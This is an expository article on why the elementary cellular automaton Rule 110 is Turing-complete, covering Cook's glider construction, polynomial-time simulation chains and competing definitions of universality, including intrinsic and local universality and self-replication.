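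Any cyclic tag system can meet the restriction with padding, which adds five 0s after every bit of every word and of the starting string, and five empty words after every word in the list. For example, the list (11, 0) becomes 100000100000, five empty words, 000000 and five more empty words, and the starting string 10 becomes 100000000000. Each step of the old system then takes six steps in the new one. The first does the same work as the old step, and the other five only delete padding.

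Cook's first design, from February 1994, used another of the three alignments that leave a C₂. With that alignment, one of the distance equations had an even number on one side and an odd number on the other, so no word lengths could satisfy it. He found and fixed the problem within weeks.

The starting row must also contain every glider at the right stage of its cycle. Cook's compiler does this with blocks that fit together like jigsaw pieces. Each block has zigzag left and right edges and shows one cluster of gliders over up to 30 successive rows, because an Ē repeats every 30 steps. Fitting two blocks together along their edges puts their clusters the correct distance apart. A horizontal line through all the blocks then gives the starting row. In practice, the compiler only has to store the rows of each block and keep track of where it is on the zigzag.

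### Two infinite patterns

Each copy of a word can be used only once, and each clock signal, called an ossifier, disappears when it turns moving gliders into stored ones. Since the simulated machine may run forever, it needs an unlimited supply of both, which the starting row contains in advance. The coded list of words repeats forever to the right of the string, and groups of ossifiers repeat forever to the left. The two patterns have to differ because they send different gliders in opposite directions. Rule 110 has a glider gun, but the construction does not use it to produce either supply.

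The left-hand pattern consists mostly of gaps. If a group of ossifiers arrives too early, it reaches the stored string before there are new bits to convert, and damages it. Cook makes the gap between groups long enough for the whole list to go past, with a safety margin. In units of plain background, the gap is

76 × (1s in the list) + 80 × (0s in the list) + 60 × (non-empty words) + 43 × (empty words).

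For the padded version of (11, 0), this is 76 × 2 + 80 × 16 + 60 × 2 + 43 × 10 = 1,982 units. A fixed gap is enough only if the cyclic tag system never goes too long without appending something. Systems compiled from a Turing machine append at least one non-empty word in every pass through the list until the machine halts. Cook notes that for a system without such a limit, the gaps would have to keep growing, and the left-hand side would no longer be periodic.

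Wolfram Science's *Initial conditions [for rule 110]* gives a program for a version of the construction and some of the resulting block sizes. The smallest example, a list consisting of one empty word with the starting string 1, needs a left block of 7,204 cells, a middle block of 1,873 and a right block of 7,088. A list with two non-empty words, 000000 and 111111, each followed by an empty one, needs blocks of 105,736, 34,717 and 95,404 cells. Much of this is padding, and the part of the middle block that encodes the string grows by only about 180 cells per bit.

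Nobody has shown that Rule 110 is still Turing-complete when all but finitely many cells start as 0. In the Game of Life, Chapman's counter machine and Rendell's 2011 machine both start from a finite pattern, so the result for Life is stronger in this respect.

### A second proof, and what computers have checked

Cook proves by induction that the collisions happen correctly. The spacing in each collision follows from earlier collisions around the same patch of background, so if every kind of patch leads to the correct next collision, all the collisions are correct. The proof involves measuring distances for every case, and the induction starts from spacings Cook has already chosen.

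Richard proves the result differently, drawing the collisions first and calculating the spacings afterwards. The proof uses 18 particles (gliders or similar moving structures) and 23 collisions. A diagram shows particles as lines and collisions as the points where they meet. Nicolas Ollinger and Richard had already shown that a computer can calculate every set of spacings for which the automaton produces any given finite diagram. Richard combines the 23 collisions into a small number of larger diagrams, such as "a stored 1 meets a leader", and checks that their spacings are compatible. Most are, but each deleted bit causes a small shift that nothing else corrects. Six of these shifts add up to one that the construction can absorb, so the multiple of six appears here too.

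Several people have run the construction and found errors of detail. Martínez and colleagues rebuilt it and found mistakes in the version printed in *A New Kind of Science*, some of which prevented it from working. Cook clarified them in 2002. Cotler and colleagues found in their simulations that Cook's cluster for an empty word fails when two empty words occur in a row, and they introduced a second cluster for that case. The case is common because compiled lists contain long runs of empty words, but the correction does not change the overall scheme.

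Wolfram hoped for a proof that a computer could check completely, and Cook offered the 2009 version as a starting point for one. So far there are only parts of such a proof, in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify:

- Wolfram Cloud's *Cocke-Minsky Universality Chain* proves that a cyclic tag system simulates a 2-tag system, with 2k steps for each tag step. It assumes that a 2-tag system can simulate a Turing machine.
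- Spivack's library proves basic facts about cyclic tag systems, the 14-cell background and the stationary gliders. Cook's theorem, that Rule 110 can carry out any computation, enters as an axiom.
- Wolfram Cloud's *ECA Klein-4 Symmetries (Mirror, Complement, Combined)* proves that Rule 110 is equivalent to Rules 124, 137 and 193, which come from exchanging left and right, 0 and 1, or both. They are therefore Turing-complete if Rule 110 is.

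The collisions between gliders, which make up most of Cook's proof, are missing from all three.

Spivack's library also contains a theorem that presents Rule 110 as universal without relying on Cook. It relies instead on the NAND function in the rule table: when the centre cell is 1, its next state is 0 if both neighbours are 1, and 1 otherwise. Any logic circuit can be built from NAND gates, but a circuit also needs a way to carry one gate's output to the next, which the rule table alone does not provide. Rule 76 has the same NAND in its table and leaves every 0 unchanged. Its first step turns off each 1 between two other 1s. This leaves no block of three 1s, so the row never changes again. The argument from NAND would apply equally to Rule 76, so it cannot replace the construction with gliders.

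### From exponential to polynomial time

Cook's original chain takes exponentially long because the tag system writes numbers in unary, as runs of the same letter. As in the counter machines, these numbers can grow exponentially with the length of the tape, and the tag system has to go through a whole run to move the head once. With 1,000 symbols on one side of the head, the run could have more than 10³⁰⁰ letters.

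A binary code would be much shorter, but it is hard to use in a tag system, which has no easy way to detect which symbols are next to each other. A Turing machine can store the symbol it has just scanned while it reads the next, whereas a tag system has hardly any memory apart from its alignment with the string, and that alignment has to last for a whole pass. Cook calls this difficulty the geometry problem. For decades the only known solution was to use unary, where the order of the symbols within a run does not matter.

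In *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, Neary and Woods (2006) avoided this problem by replacing the 2-tag system with a clockwise Turing machine. Its tape is a ring, and its head moves only clockwise. The head can split a cell in two to lengthen the tape. To simulate a move to the left, the head leaves a marker and travels all the way around the ring, shifting all the other symbols one cell clockwise. This is slow, but the running time grows only with the square of the original machine's. The clockwise machine is also well suited to simulation by a cyclic tag system, which likewise goes through its string in one direction and adds new symbols at the end.

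The cyclic tag system still has to pick out the one symbol under the head. In each round, it marks every second remaining candidate as ruled out. With eight symbols, the candidates go from 1 to 8, to 1, 3, 5 and 7, then 1 and 5, and finally 1. A set of counter symbols, whose number is a power of two, is halved in the same way. When an odd number of them is left for the first time, the alignment changes, which ends the search.

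The Turing machine's state also takes effect through alignment. Each state's code has a different length, so the state determines which part of the list is current when the system reaches the selected symbol. That part contains the words for this state, and the symbol's 1s and 0s determine which of them the system appends. One step of the clockwise machine on a tape of n symbols takes a number of cyclic tag steps proportional to n log n. With 1,000 symbols, there are about ten rounds of halving.

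*Small weakly universal Turing machines* adds that Rule 110 runs cyclic tag systems in linear time, so the whole chain now takes polynomial time. Cook's small Turing machines that simulate Rule 110 also take polynomial time. Woods and Neary also showed that 2-tag systems can simulate Turing machines in polynomial time without the old unary code. The exponential slowdown therefore came entirely from the way Cocke and Minsky encoded the tape, not from tag systems or Rule 110.

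The speed-up allowed Neary and Woods to prove that predicting Rule 110, which means finding a cell's state after t steps from a given starting row, is P-complete. Direct simulation solves this problem in polynomial time, because the answer depends on 2t + 1 starting cells and takes t² applications of the rule to work out. To show that the problem is as hard as any other in this class, they encode a polynomial-time Turing machine as a starting row and ask for the state of the cells that will contain its answer. Cook's original chain would have made t exponentially large, and the argument would have failed, but the new chain keeps t polynomial. A fast parallel method for predicting Rule 110 would therefore give one for every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

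*Small weakly universal Turing machines* notes that prediction remains P-complete when only bounded starting rows are allowed. Gliders that start more than t cells away cannot affect a cell's state after t steps, so a long enough piece of each side pattern is sufficient. The infinite patterns are needed only for computations whose length nobody can bound in advance.

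## Whether the automaton or its encoding does the computing

Cook's encoder compiles a program, pads it and fills an infinite row with gliders before Rule 110 takes its first step. This preparation raises the question of how much computing is left for the automaton. There can be none if nothing limits what the encoder E and the decoder D may do, because the simulation equation D(Fⁿ(E(x))) = Tⁿ(x) then holds even for an automaton that only moves its row one cell to the left at every step.

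### An automaton that only shifts

The trick is to let the encoder run the Turing machine in advance and write its successive descriptions along the row. Take the machine that adds one to a binary number. Write q in front of the scanned digit while the machine is working, and h once it has halted. Starting from eleven, it goes through 101q1, 10q10, 1q000 and 1h100. The encoder writes these one after another, beginning at a cell called the origin and leaving a blank cell after each. The decoder reads the description that has arrived at the origin:

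| Automaton steps | Row from the origin onwards | Decoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101q1 10q10 1q000 1h100 … | 101q1 |
| 6 | 10q10 1q000 1h100 1h100 … | 10q10 |
| 12 | 1q000 1h100 1h100 1h100 … | 1q000 |
| 18 | 1h100 1h100 1h100 1h100 … | 1h100 |

The delay is the length of the current description plus one, which is always six here. Every output is correct, so the equation holds. The same method works for a universal machine, and the shift automaton would then count as Turing-complete.

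Cotler and colleagues also describe an automaton that leaves the computation to the decoder. It keeps the machine's starting description unchanged and adds a 1 to a tally beside it at every step. After k steps, the decoder counts the 1s, runs the machine for k steps from the starting description and gives the result. The equation holds again, even though the automaton has only counted steps.

Computational misattribution is crediting a system with a computation that its encoder or decoder performed. Unrestricted mappings from algorithms onto neural networks raise the same problem. A proposed remedy is to require that the encoder and decoder be computationally simpler than the computation attributed to the automaton. This principle is hard to turn into a definition, which would have to exclude the shift automaton, which only moves its row of cells sideways, but include Rule 110, even though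 both use an encoder that fills an infinite row.

### Why early definitions failed

Durand and Róka (1998), in *The Game of Life*, complain that none of the authors they had read on universal automata defined the term. For most models of computation, this omission does little harm. A Turing machine's input is finite, so it is enough to require a computable encoder, meaning one that a program can carry out and always finish. Such an encoder cannot write down the whole run of a machine that never halts, and it cannot determine in advance which machines will halt.

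An automaton's starting configuration is infinite, so no program can finish writing it. One solution is to allow only configurations in which all but finitely many cells are quiescent. Durand and Róka rejected this because some automata have no quiescent state and many published constructions need a repeating background.

Another solution is to require that a program can calculate the starting state of any cell from the input and the cell's position. The shift automaton still meets this requirement. Suppose the row begins with the input word w, and the k-th cell after it is 1 if a universal machine halts on w in exactly k steps, and 0 otherwise. A program can calculate each of these cells by running the machine for k steps. But the row as a whole encodes whether the machine halts on w, and the automaton only has to carry the 1, if there is one, to the origin.

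Durand and Róka compromised by requiring the starting configuration to be periodic outside a finite region, which a program must calculate from the input. Other programs determine whether a configuration counts as halted and translate its non-periodic part into an output. All of these programs must always finish. These conditions exclude the row of precomputed descriptions, because a record of a machine whose tape keeps growing never becomes periodic.

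This definition does not limit how much work the decoding may take. The tally automaton still counts as universal because it starts from a finite pattern, and a program that always finishes can decode k 1s by running the machine for k steps. Ollinger, in a review that Cotler and colleagues quote, also found that an encoding flaw in the definition makes very simple automata universal. He found none of the existing definitions completely convincing and chose not to add another.

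Richard's criterion for Rule 110 depends only on whether a fixed word ever appears, and it excludes both examples because it has no decoder. The starting row consists of a finite middle part with a repeating word on each side, and the encoder must compute these three pieces using working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. In the shift automaton, a word can appear later only if it is already in the starting row, so a program can check for it by searching the middle part and a few repetitions on either side. If the shift automaton were universal in this sense, that check would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The tally automaton fails for a similar reason, since its rows are just as easy to predict.

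### Local universality

Cotler and colleagues wanted a definition that preserves the machine's whole history, partly so that they could compare universality with self-replication. They call an automaton locally universal if it simulates a universal Turing machine under these restrictions:

- The encoder produces a finite pattern around the origin and chooses one background from a finite list, which is the same for all inputs. Each background consists of a few regions filled with repeating patterns.
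- The decoder and the delay function read only a finite window around the origin.
- All three must finish within a time that depends only on the size of the used part of the machine's tape. Any computable function of that size may serve as the limit.

The window may move along the row at a constant speed. Rule 110 needs a moving window because the place where the next word meets the string moves left as the computation goes on.

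These restrictions rule out the precomputed row. The encoder must stop after a limited time, so it can write only finitely many descriptions of the machine. Once these have passed the origin, only the repeating background arrives, and it carries no information about the machine. Moving the window along with the row does not help, because the decoder then reads the same cells forever.

The tally automaton fails if the machine loops on a short stretch of tape. To find which stage of the loop the machine has reached, the decoder has to count all the 1s. Their number grows without limit, while the tape and the time available stay short.

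The decoder can get around its time limit, however, because the definition requires the automaton to simulate only one universal machine, and some universal machines use more and more tape for as long as they run. For example, a machine can sweep back and forth across its tape and add a square whenever it reaches an end. If such a machine is still running after k steps, its tape has at least about √k squares. A decoder whose time limit is a suitable polynomial in the tape's length can then repeat all k steps from the beginning, or stop earlier if the machine halts. With this choice of machine, even the tally automaton is locally universal. Requiring the automaton to also simulate machines that stay on a short tape would rule out this decoder.

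### The encoder and decoder for Rule 110

Because of this gap, it matters what the encoder and decoder for Rule 110 actually do, as well as whether they satisfy the definition. Cook described the encoder in full, but did not specify when to read the row or how to decode it. Cotler and colleagues supplied both as explicit algorithms. They use Neary and Woods's faster chain of simulations. For its last link, from the cyclic tag system to Rule 110, the costs grow with the number of bits n in the tag system's string:

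| Part | What it does | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | replaces each bit with a fixed set of gliders | n | constant |
| Delay function | runs a copy of Rule 110 until the next leader is about to hit the next stored bit, and counts the steps | n² | n |
| Decoder | runs a copy of Rule 110 until the moving bits have become stored bits, then reads them all | n² | n |

The time is n² because the copy of Rule 110 runs for about n steps on a piece of the row whose length is also proportional to n. "About to hit" means less than 300 cells away. The window moves left at the same speed as the leaders. After each step of the tag system, the window also jumps by the average length of an encoded word, which keeps the current leader near the middle.

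Cotler and colleagues combine the links to prove that Rule 110 is locally universal. The encoder, decoder and delay function need polynomial time and linear memory, and Rule 110 takes a polynomial number of steps for each step of the universal machine.

The decoder runs Rule 110 itself, but only to bring the moving bits to their places. It first cuts the row off at the next leader, so no further bit can disappear from the string. The moving bits have already passed the acceptor, so they belong to the string and their order is final.

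Decoding time also does not depend on how long the computation has been running. A 600-bit string takes about as long to decode after a million steps of the tag system as after ten. The tally automaton's decoder would have to run the million steps itself, whereas Rule 110 has already run them before decoding begins.

### The dispute over repeating backgrounds

Local universality allows infinite backgrounds, but some definitions of universality do not. *About Strongly Universal Cellular Automata* (2013) calls an automaton strongly universal only if all but finitely many cells start in a quiescent state and the computation halts exactly when two successive configurations are identical. Weak universality requires neither, and the starting configuration may be infinite as long as it is periodic outside a bounded region. Rule 110 is the best-known weakly universal automaton.

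Rule 110 cannot meet the halting condition from any finite pattern that contains a 1, because such a pattern grows to the left at every step. Durand and Róka considered a similar condition, that the automaton must eventually enter a cycle, and found it too restrictive because it excludes billiard models, which compute with colliding balls. The more interesting question is whether Rule 110 could compute from a finite pattern with a different halting signal.

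The argument for requiring a finite start is that a Turing machine's tape is blank beyond the input, so the machine has to write everything else it uses. Cook's construction instead starts with a row that already contains endless copies of the word list and endless ossifiers.

Repeating backgrounds also allow smaller universal systems. Cotler and colleagues mention two early two-dimensional automata by Banks, both with a five-cell neighbourhood. The one that works from finite patterns has three states, while the one that needs an infinite starting pattern has only two.

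Turing machines follow a similar pattern. A semi-weak machine has a repeating word on one side of its tape, and a weak one has repeating words on both sides. According to *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011), the weakly universal machines that Cook, Eppstein and Wolfram based on Rule 110 were significantly smaller than the existing semi-weak ones. *Small weakly universal Turing machines* reduced the size further, to two states and four symbols, three states and three symbols, or six states and two symbols.

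The background contributes the program and an unlimited supply of material, but it cannot do the computing alone, because it contains very little information. The program published by Wolfram Science describes the whole infinite row with three finite blocks. The state of a background cell, however far away, depends only on its position within a block. In Durand and Róka's counterexample, by contrast, each cell takes longer to calculate than the one before.

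The background is the same for every input to the universal machine, so it cannot contain the answer for any particular input. A program can predict whether the halting word will ever appear when the shift automaton runs from one of these starting rows, but no program can do this in general when Rule 110 runs from the same rows. The difference must therefore come from the rule.

Richard accepted repeating backgrounds because finite configurations were too restrictive for Rule 110. This seems reasonable for deciding whether the automaton or its encoder does the computing, but Cook's proof does not show what the automaton can build from a finite starting configuration.

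Nobody knows whether Rule 110 is Turing-complete from finite patterns. In *Is Wolfram and Cook's (2, 5) Turing machine really universal?*, a discussion on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, Cook (2012) wrote that nobody had proved this, or claimed to, for Rule 110 or any of the Turing machines that simulate it. Woods (2012) replied that the machine under discussion, which has two states and five symbols, might not compute much on a blank tape, since nobody had designed it for one. He thought it would be a breakthrough to prove either that some machine of this size is universal on a blank tape or that none is.

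No proof for finite patterns appears to have been published by December 2026. The three simple rules that Noronha combined in October 2026 get their universality from Cook's construction, so they need repeating backgrounds too. A proof like Cook's would need a finite pattern that keeps producing the word list, the ossifiers and the 14-cell background they travel through. More generally, *Universality Frontier for Asynchronous Cellular Automata* (Baburin, Cook and colleagues, 2025) describes the boundary between universal and non-universal automata as still not fully understood.

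### Starting configurations that nobody encoded

Limits on the encoder and decoder make it possible to show that the automaton does the computing, but only for rows that the encoder can produce. The simulation equation applies to the encoded row E(x) and the rows that follow from it. For any other starting row, the decoder may have no output, and the equation doesn't restrict what the automaton does.

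When the encoder prepares the row, Noronha's automaton reproduces Rule 110 exactly. Noronha also started it from random rows on rings of various sizes. At first, different regions of the ring followed Rule 110 out of step, so when one region was in a readable state, its neighbour could be a step ahead or behind. The boundaries between regions moved, and some destroyed each other when they collided. On the larger rings, 91% to 100% of runs ended with the whole ring in step, after a time that grew roughly with the square of the ring's size. In the remaining runs, boundaries kept moving until the simulation ended.

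None of these boundaries occur when the encoder prepares the row, so the exact simulation gives no information about them. Once a ring is in step, it runs Rule 110 from a row that nobody designed. That row may contain gliders, but there is no reason to expect a word list, stored bits and ossifiers with the right spacing. Cook's proof does not determine which collisions will happen there, or whether they carry out any computation that can be described more simply than by listing the rows.

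## Kinds of universality and what each one implies

Turing completeness concerns one simulated machine and the rows its encoder prepares. Intrinsic universality is stricter: the automaton must be able to simulate every other automaton of the same dimension, from every starting configuration, with the whole grid taking part. The two properties have different consequences, as do several weaker ones also called universality. Theyssier (2021), in *The Mirage of Universality in Cellular Automata*, warns against "the illusion that there must be universal consequences" whichever definition one uses.

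### One automaton inside another

Rule 90 turns a cell into 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and into 0 otherwise. Rule 94 does the same, except that a 1 between two 0s stays 1. Riedel and Zenil (2015), in *Cross-boundary Behavioural Reprogrammability Reveals Evidence of Pervasive Universality*, show that Rule 94 can nevertheless simulate Rule 90. The encoder writes every cell twice, and the decoder reads every second row:

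| Step of Rule 94 | Blocks | Decoded row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 00 11 00 00 | 0 0 1 0 0 |
| 1 | 00 01 11 10 00 | none |
| 2 | 00 11 00 11 00 | 0 1 0 1 0 |
| 3 | 01 11 11 11 10 | none |
| 4 | 11 00 00 00 11 | 1 0 0 0 1 |

This works for any starting row. The cells always form equal pairs, though at odd steps each pair straddles two blocks. A single 1 therefore never appears between two 0s, so the two rules always give the same result. Two steps of Rule 90 combine the cells two places to the left and right, which belong to the neighbouring blocks.

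The general definition uses three operations. Rescaling groups the cells into blocks of a fixed size and treats a fixed number of steps as one. The result is another cellular automaton, whose states are the possible blocks: in the example, 00, 01, 10 and 11. Restriction keeps only some of these states, here 00 and 11, provided that the automaton never leaves them. Projection translates the remaining blocks into states of the simulated automaton, and several blocks may stand for the same state. If G is the rescaled automaton, F the simulated one and π the projection, then

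π(G(c)) = F(π(c)) for every configuration c made up of the permitted blocks.

An automaton is intrinsically universal if, for every automaton F of the same dimension, some block size, number of steps and projection satisfy this equation. Cotler and colleagues call a slightly broader version global universality and contrast it with the local universality they proved for Rule 110.

The encoder and decoder are now fixed tables that treat every block the same way. They can't run a Turing machine in advance or repeat a long computation afterwards, so the automaton must be doing the computing. It also takes a constant number of steps to simulate each step. Noronha's simulation of Rule 110 is an example.

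An intrinsically universal automaton has a fixed number of states but must simulate automata with far more, so its blocks of cells must be large enough to hold a coded state and a way to apply the simulated rule. The automaton itself can still be small. *Intrinsically Universal Cellular Automata* (Ollinger, 2009) lists Banks's two-state automaton and a one-dimensional example with four states and a three-cell neighbourhood.

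Durand and Róka showed that the Game of Life is intrinsically universal too. Myreen and Carneiro's grid of circuits, which simulates Life within Life, gives an idea of how this is possible. With circuits for a different local rule, the grid would simulate a different automaton.

### Why reversible automata fall short

Intrinsic universality implies Turing completeness, because an intrinsically universal automaton can simulate an automaton, such as Smith's, that contains a universal Turing machine. The block encoding adds only a table lookup to the encoder and decoder.

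The converse fails, and reversible automata are the counterexamples. In a reversible automaton, no two configurations have the same successor, so one can always run its history backwards. Morita and Harao showed that a one-dimensional reversible automaton can simulate any reversible Turing machine, and some reversible Turing machines are universal. But Hertling proved that a reversible automaton cannot simulate, block by block, irreversible automata of the same dimension.

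The trivial automaton that turns every cell into 0 shows why. Suppose that a reversible automaton simulates it. There are only finitely many rings of n permitted blocks. In one simulated step, the reversible automaton turns each of these rings into one of these rings and never turns two into the same one, so it must reach all of them, including some that decode to all 1s. But after that step, every ring must decode to all 0s. This contradiction means that no reversible automaton can simulate even this trivial one, including those that are Turing-complete.

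A Turing machine that erases its tape causes no such difficulty, because a reversible machine can record what it erases on blank tape, which never runs out. A block simulation has no room for a growing record, because every block already stands for a cell and has a fixed size. Cotler and colleagues describe a construction by Morita in which a reversible one-dimensional automaton simulates an irreversible one on finite patterns. It avoids the problem by letting the time per simulated step grow with the width of the pattern, which a block simulation doesn't allow.

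### Rule 110 is still an open case

Nobody knows whether Rule 110 is intrinsically universal. Ollinger listed the question as an open problem in 2009, and Cotler and colleagues still described it as open in October 2025. Ollinger reports that a careful study of the collisions shows that Cook's construction can't settle it, although Wolfram had claimed that it does. Cook's gliders run one cyclic tag system in one part of an infinite row. For intrinsic universality, the machinery would have to fit into a block, work alongside identical blocks and exchange information with both neighbours.

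A negative answer would also be hard to prove, because the proof would have to exclude every block size. Ollinger also proved that no program can decide, for every automaton, whether it is intrinsically universal.

Some tests can show that an automaton is not intrinsically universal. In *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata*, Goles, Meunier and colleagues (2009) imagine two people who each know one part of a starting row and want to predict the state of a cell. Both can compute as much as they like, and only the bits they exchange count. If the automaton is intrinsically universal, the number of bits needed in the worst case grows in proportion to the length of the row. Rule 90 fails this test because one bit is always enough. After any number of steps, each cell is 0 or 1 depending on whether the sum of certain starting cells is even or odd, so one person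 can add up the relevant cells in their own part and send whether the result is even or odd. Goles and colleagues excluded several other elementary rules with similar tests, but not Rule 110. According to Riedel and Zenil, none of the 256 elementary rules is known to be intrinsically universal.

### Predicting the long run and the short run

People often draw two conclusions from a proof of universality: that some questions about the automaton's future are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer them all correctly, and that there is no shortcut for predicting it. These are separate properties. Theyssier expresses them as two problems about one-dimensional automata:

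- Reachability: given a starting row that is periodic outside a finite part, will a certain cell ever enter a certain state?
- Prediction: given enough of the starting row, what is the state of a certain cell after t steps?

For Rule 110, Cook's proof showed only that reachability is undecidable, and Neary and Woods later showed that prediction is P-complete. Theyssier gives two automata for which only one of the two problems is hard.

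In a freezing automaton, the states are ordered and a cell can only move to a lower one, so a cell with k possible states changes at most k − 1 times. Its history over t steps is a list of at most k − 1 moments, each of which takes about log t bits to store. A program that may guess can predict the automaton by going through the cells from left to right, guessing each one's list and checking that neighbouring lists obey the local rule. It only has to store three lists at a time, so prediction belongs to NLOGSPACE, the class of problems that a guessing program can solve with logarithmic memory. Every problem in this class has a fast parallel solution, which most researchers believe P-complete problems lack.

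A freezing automaton can nevertheless compute without limit, because the times at which cells change can store numbers. If one signal moves right through fresh cells and a second follows n steps behind, the delay n acts as a counter. Holding the follower back for one step adds 1, and holding the leader back subtracts 1. The counter is zero when the two travel together. More followers provide more counters, and a few counters are enough to simulate any Turing machine. Each cell changes only a few times as the signals pass, and once more if a last signal runs back to the start. That signal is sent only if the machine halts, so it is undecidable whether it will ever arrive.

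Theyssier's second automaton has the opposite properties. It simulates another automaton for which prediction is P-complete, such as Rule 110, but only inside finite zones with blank cells on either side. A single head moves back and forth in each zone. As it moves right, it updates the cells one by one, and each cell stores its old state so that the next cell's update can use it. Whenever the head reaches an edge, it turns around and the zone shrinks by one cell.

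Each round trip thus simulates one step of Rule 110 and shrinks the zone by two cells. The state of a cell after t steps of Rule 110 depends on 2t + 1 starting cells. A zone of that width shrinks to a single cell after t round trips, which is just enough to predict that state. The slowdown is only quadratic, and prediction is therefore P-complete.

Reachability, however, is easy to decide. A finite zone of n cells is used up in about n² steps. If a zone extends infinitely far in one direction, its head turns around at most once and never comes back. If a zone starts with two heads, an error state soon appears and spreads over everything. In every case, a program can calculate in advance a time by which a given cell will have stopped changing, so it only has to simulate the automaton until then.

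| Automaton | Will the cell ever enter the state? | What is its state after t steps? |
|---|---|---|
| Theyssier's freezing automaton | undecidable | easy |
| Theyssier's shrinking zones | easy | P-complete |
| Rule 110 | undecidable | P-complete |
| Any intrinsically universal automaton | undecidable | P-complete |

Intrinsic universality implies both kinds of hardness because a block simulation slows the simulated automaton down only by a constant factor. Having both does not imply intrinsic universality, so these results leave the question about Rule 110 open. Goles and colleagues describe an automaton that is not intrinsically universal even though predicting it is P-complete. It runs a Turing machine so slowly that only a small part of the starting row has time to affect the answer. The two people therefore need to exchange few bits, which rules out intrinsic universality.

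### Gates that work only once

Proofs for two-dimensional automata usually construct logic gates. Gates in the Game of Life can process one signal after another, but in other automata a gate may work only once.

Theyssier reports that a two-dimensional automaton is intrinsically universal if and only if it supports reusable AND and OR gates, along with wires to connect them. NOT gates are unnecessary because a bit can travel on a pair of wires, one active for 1 and the other for 0, and swapping the wires inverts the bit. Single-use gates are enough to evaluate any finite circuit, since each gate needs to produce only one result. Prediction is therefore P-complete for any automaton that has single-use AND and OR gates and a way for wires to cross.

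Theyssier's example of an automaton with single-use gates is a variant of majority voting. Each cell is +1 or −1 and takes the majority value of the five cells in its neighbourhood, after reversing some neighbours' values according to fixed signs. The signs are symmetric, so if one cell reverses another's value, the other reverses its value too. On a finite grid with opposite edges joined, this automaton always ends up in a fixed configuration or alternates between two. It therefore can't simulate an automaton that shifts every cell's value one place to the left, which takes n steps to return to its starting configuration on a grid of width n. It also can't run a clock with a period longer than two or a memory loop like those in Life.

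### Universality behind a simple limit set

Under some definitions of universality, showing that an automaton has a simple limit set does not prove that it is not universal. The limit set contains every configuration that can still occur after arbitrarily many steps. Theyssier cites automata that simulate any chosen counter machine, but a program with a fixed amount of memory can recognise the patterns in their limit sets. A paper from 1989 stated that no program can decide which finite patterns occur in a universal automaton's limit set, which is false under these definitions.

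The same is nearly true of intrinsic universality. One can add a second layer of states to an intrinsically universal automaton, containing a "firing squad", a mechanism that makes a whole group of cells enter a special state at the same moment. The squad can fire arbitrarily late, and when it does, any pattern can appear in the first layer. Every pattern of that layer therefore belongs to the limit set, which makes the layer's part of the limit set easy to describe. The first layer can still simulate any automaton when the firing squad stays inactive.

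Adding states can also make a universal automaton fail a formal definition of universality. Delvenne, Kůrka and Blondel define universality in terms of questions about the sequences of states that a few neighbouring cells can go through. Theyssier cites an intrinsically universal automaton for which a program can answer all of these questions, so the automaton isn't universal under their definition.

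### Computing without self-replication

A cellular automaton can support universal computation without supporting self-replication. Cotler and colleagues proved this with a one-dimensional automaton they call "non-talking heads". Von Neumann's machine had both abilities: it reproduced itself and was a universal computer. Every Turing-complete programming language has programs that print their own code, but this doesn't imply that every universal automaton supports self-replication.

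Each cell of this automaton holds a tape symbol, possibly the head of a Turing machine, and possibly an arrow. A head reads, writes and moves according to the table of a universal machine. When it moves out of a cell, it leaves an arrow there pointing the way it went. The arrows in the cells a head has visited therefore point towards its present position. A head halts if it is about to enter a cell whose arrow points away from it, since that arrow must have come from another head or the starting row. Two heads also halt if they become neighbours.

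A single head on a tape without arrows never triggers these rules, so it can carry out any computation, and the automaton is Turing-complete. With several heads, each head always stays between the starting positions of its two neighbours. Heads can't pass messages through the tape, and the rule never creates new heads.

Cotler and colleagues propose a necessary condition for self-replication, not a complete definition. Some bounded pattern that goes through at least two different stages must appear in more and more copies, with a finite number at each of the times considered. The starting row may differ from a simple repeating background only in a finite region. In the non-talking heads automaton, only cells next to or containing a head can change, so every active copy needs its own head. The original pattern can't make new heads or use those in the background, which are each confined to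 their own stretch of tape. A head can copy its own description any number of times, but the copies stay inactive because no head reads them.

Intrinsically universal automata, by contrast, can always support self-replication, because they can simulate an automaton that does. Cotler and colleagues constructed a one-dimensional self-replicator for this purpose. Some reversible automata also support self-replication, although they are not intrinsically universal. This gives three classes, each strictly larger than the one before: intrinsically universal automata, automata with universal self-replicators, and locally universal automata. The middle class has no exact definition yet, so its boundaries depend partly on what Cotler and colleagues assume any definition will include. The non-talking heads result relies only on their minimal condition. Cotler and colleagues conjecture that Rule 110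 supports self-replication, but nobody has found a replicator in it.

### The Principle of Computational Equivalence

In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram draws a far broader conclusion from the discovery of universality in simple systems. His Principle of Computational Equivalence is that almost all processes, natural or artificial, whose behaviour is not obviously simple are equally sophisticated computationally. He writes that there is "essentially just one highest level of computational sophistication".

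Wolfram starts from the fact that a universal system can carry out any computation, so no system can do more. He found universality in cellular automata, Turing machines, register machines and nearly every other kind of system he studied, often with very short rules. He calls this only a first step. He expects that people will prove more and more rules universal, and that rules in nature mostly resemble randomly chosen ones. He makes exceptions for engineering and natural selection, which may favour rules with predictable behaviour. He accepts that some aspect of the Principle could be wrong.

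Two universal systems are equally sophisticated if sophistication means the set of functions that a system can compute from a suitable start, given unlimited time. Universality doesn't make them equal by most finer measures. Theyssier's freezing automaton and Rule 110 can both run any program, but predicting the next t steps is easy for the freezing automaton and P-complete for Rule 110. The Game of Life can simulate every two-dimensional automaton, while a Turing-complete reversible automaton can't simulate even the one that turns every cell into 0. Von Neumann's automaton contains machines that reproduce, and the non-talking heads automaton can't contain any.

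The best reply is that the Principle covers only almost all processes, and people designed these automata to separate one property from another. The same reply applies to an older objection. In 1956 Friedberg and Muchnik independently constructed problems that no program can solve but that are too weak to help solve the halting problem. A system can therefore be undecidable without being universal. In *Intermediate degrees*, a note in his book, Wolfram responds that this depends on looking only at a system's output, and that parts of its inner workings are universal. *On the necessity of complexity* (2012) adds that such constructions are so artificial that one is unlikely to observe them in nature. Sutner (2009), in *Computational Processes and Incompleteness*, makes this defence more precise. He defines computational processes using cellular automata, and shows that the standard technique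 for constructing such intermediate problems can't establish that an intermediate process exists.

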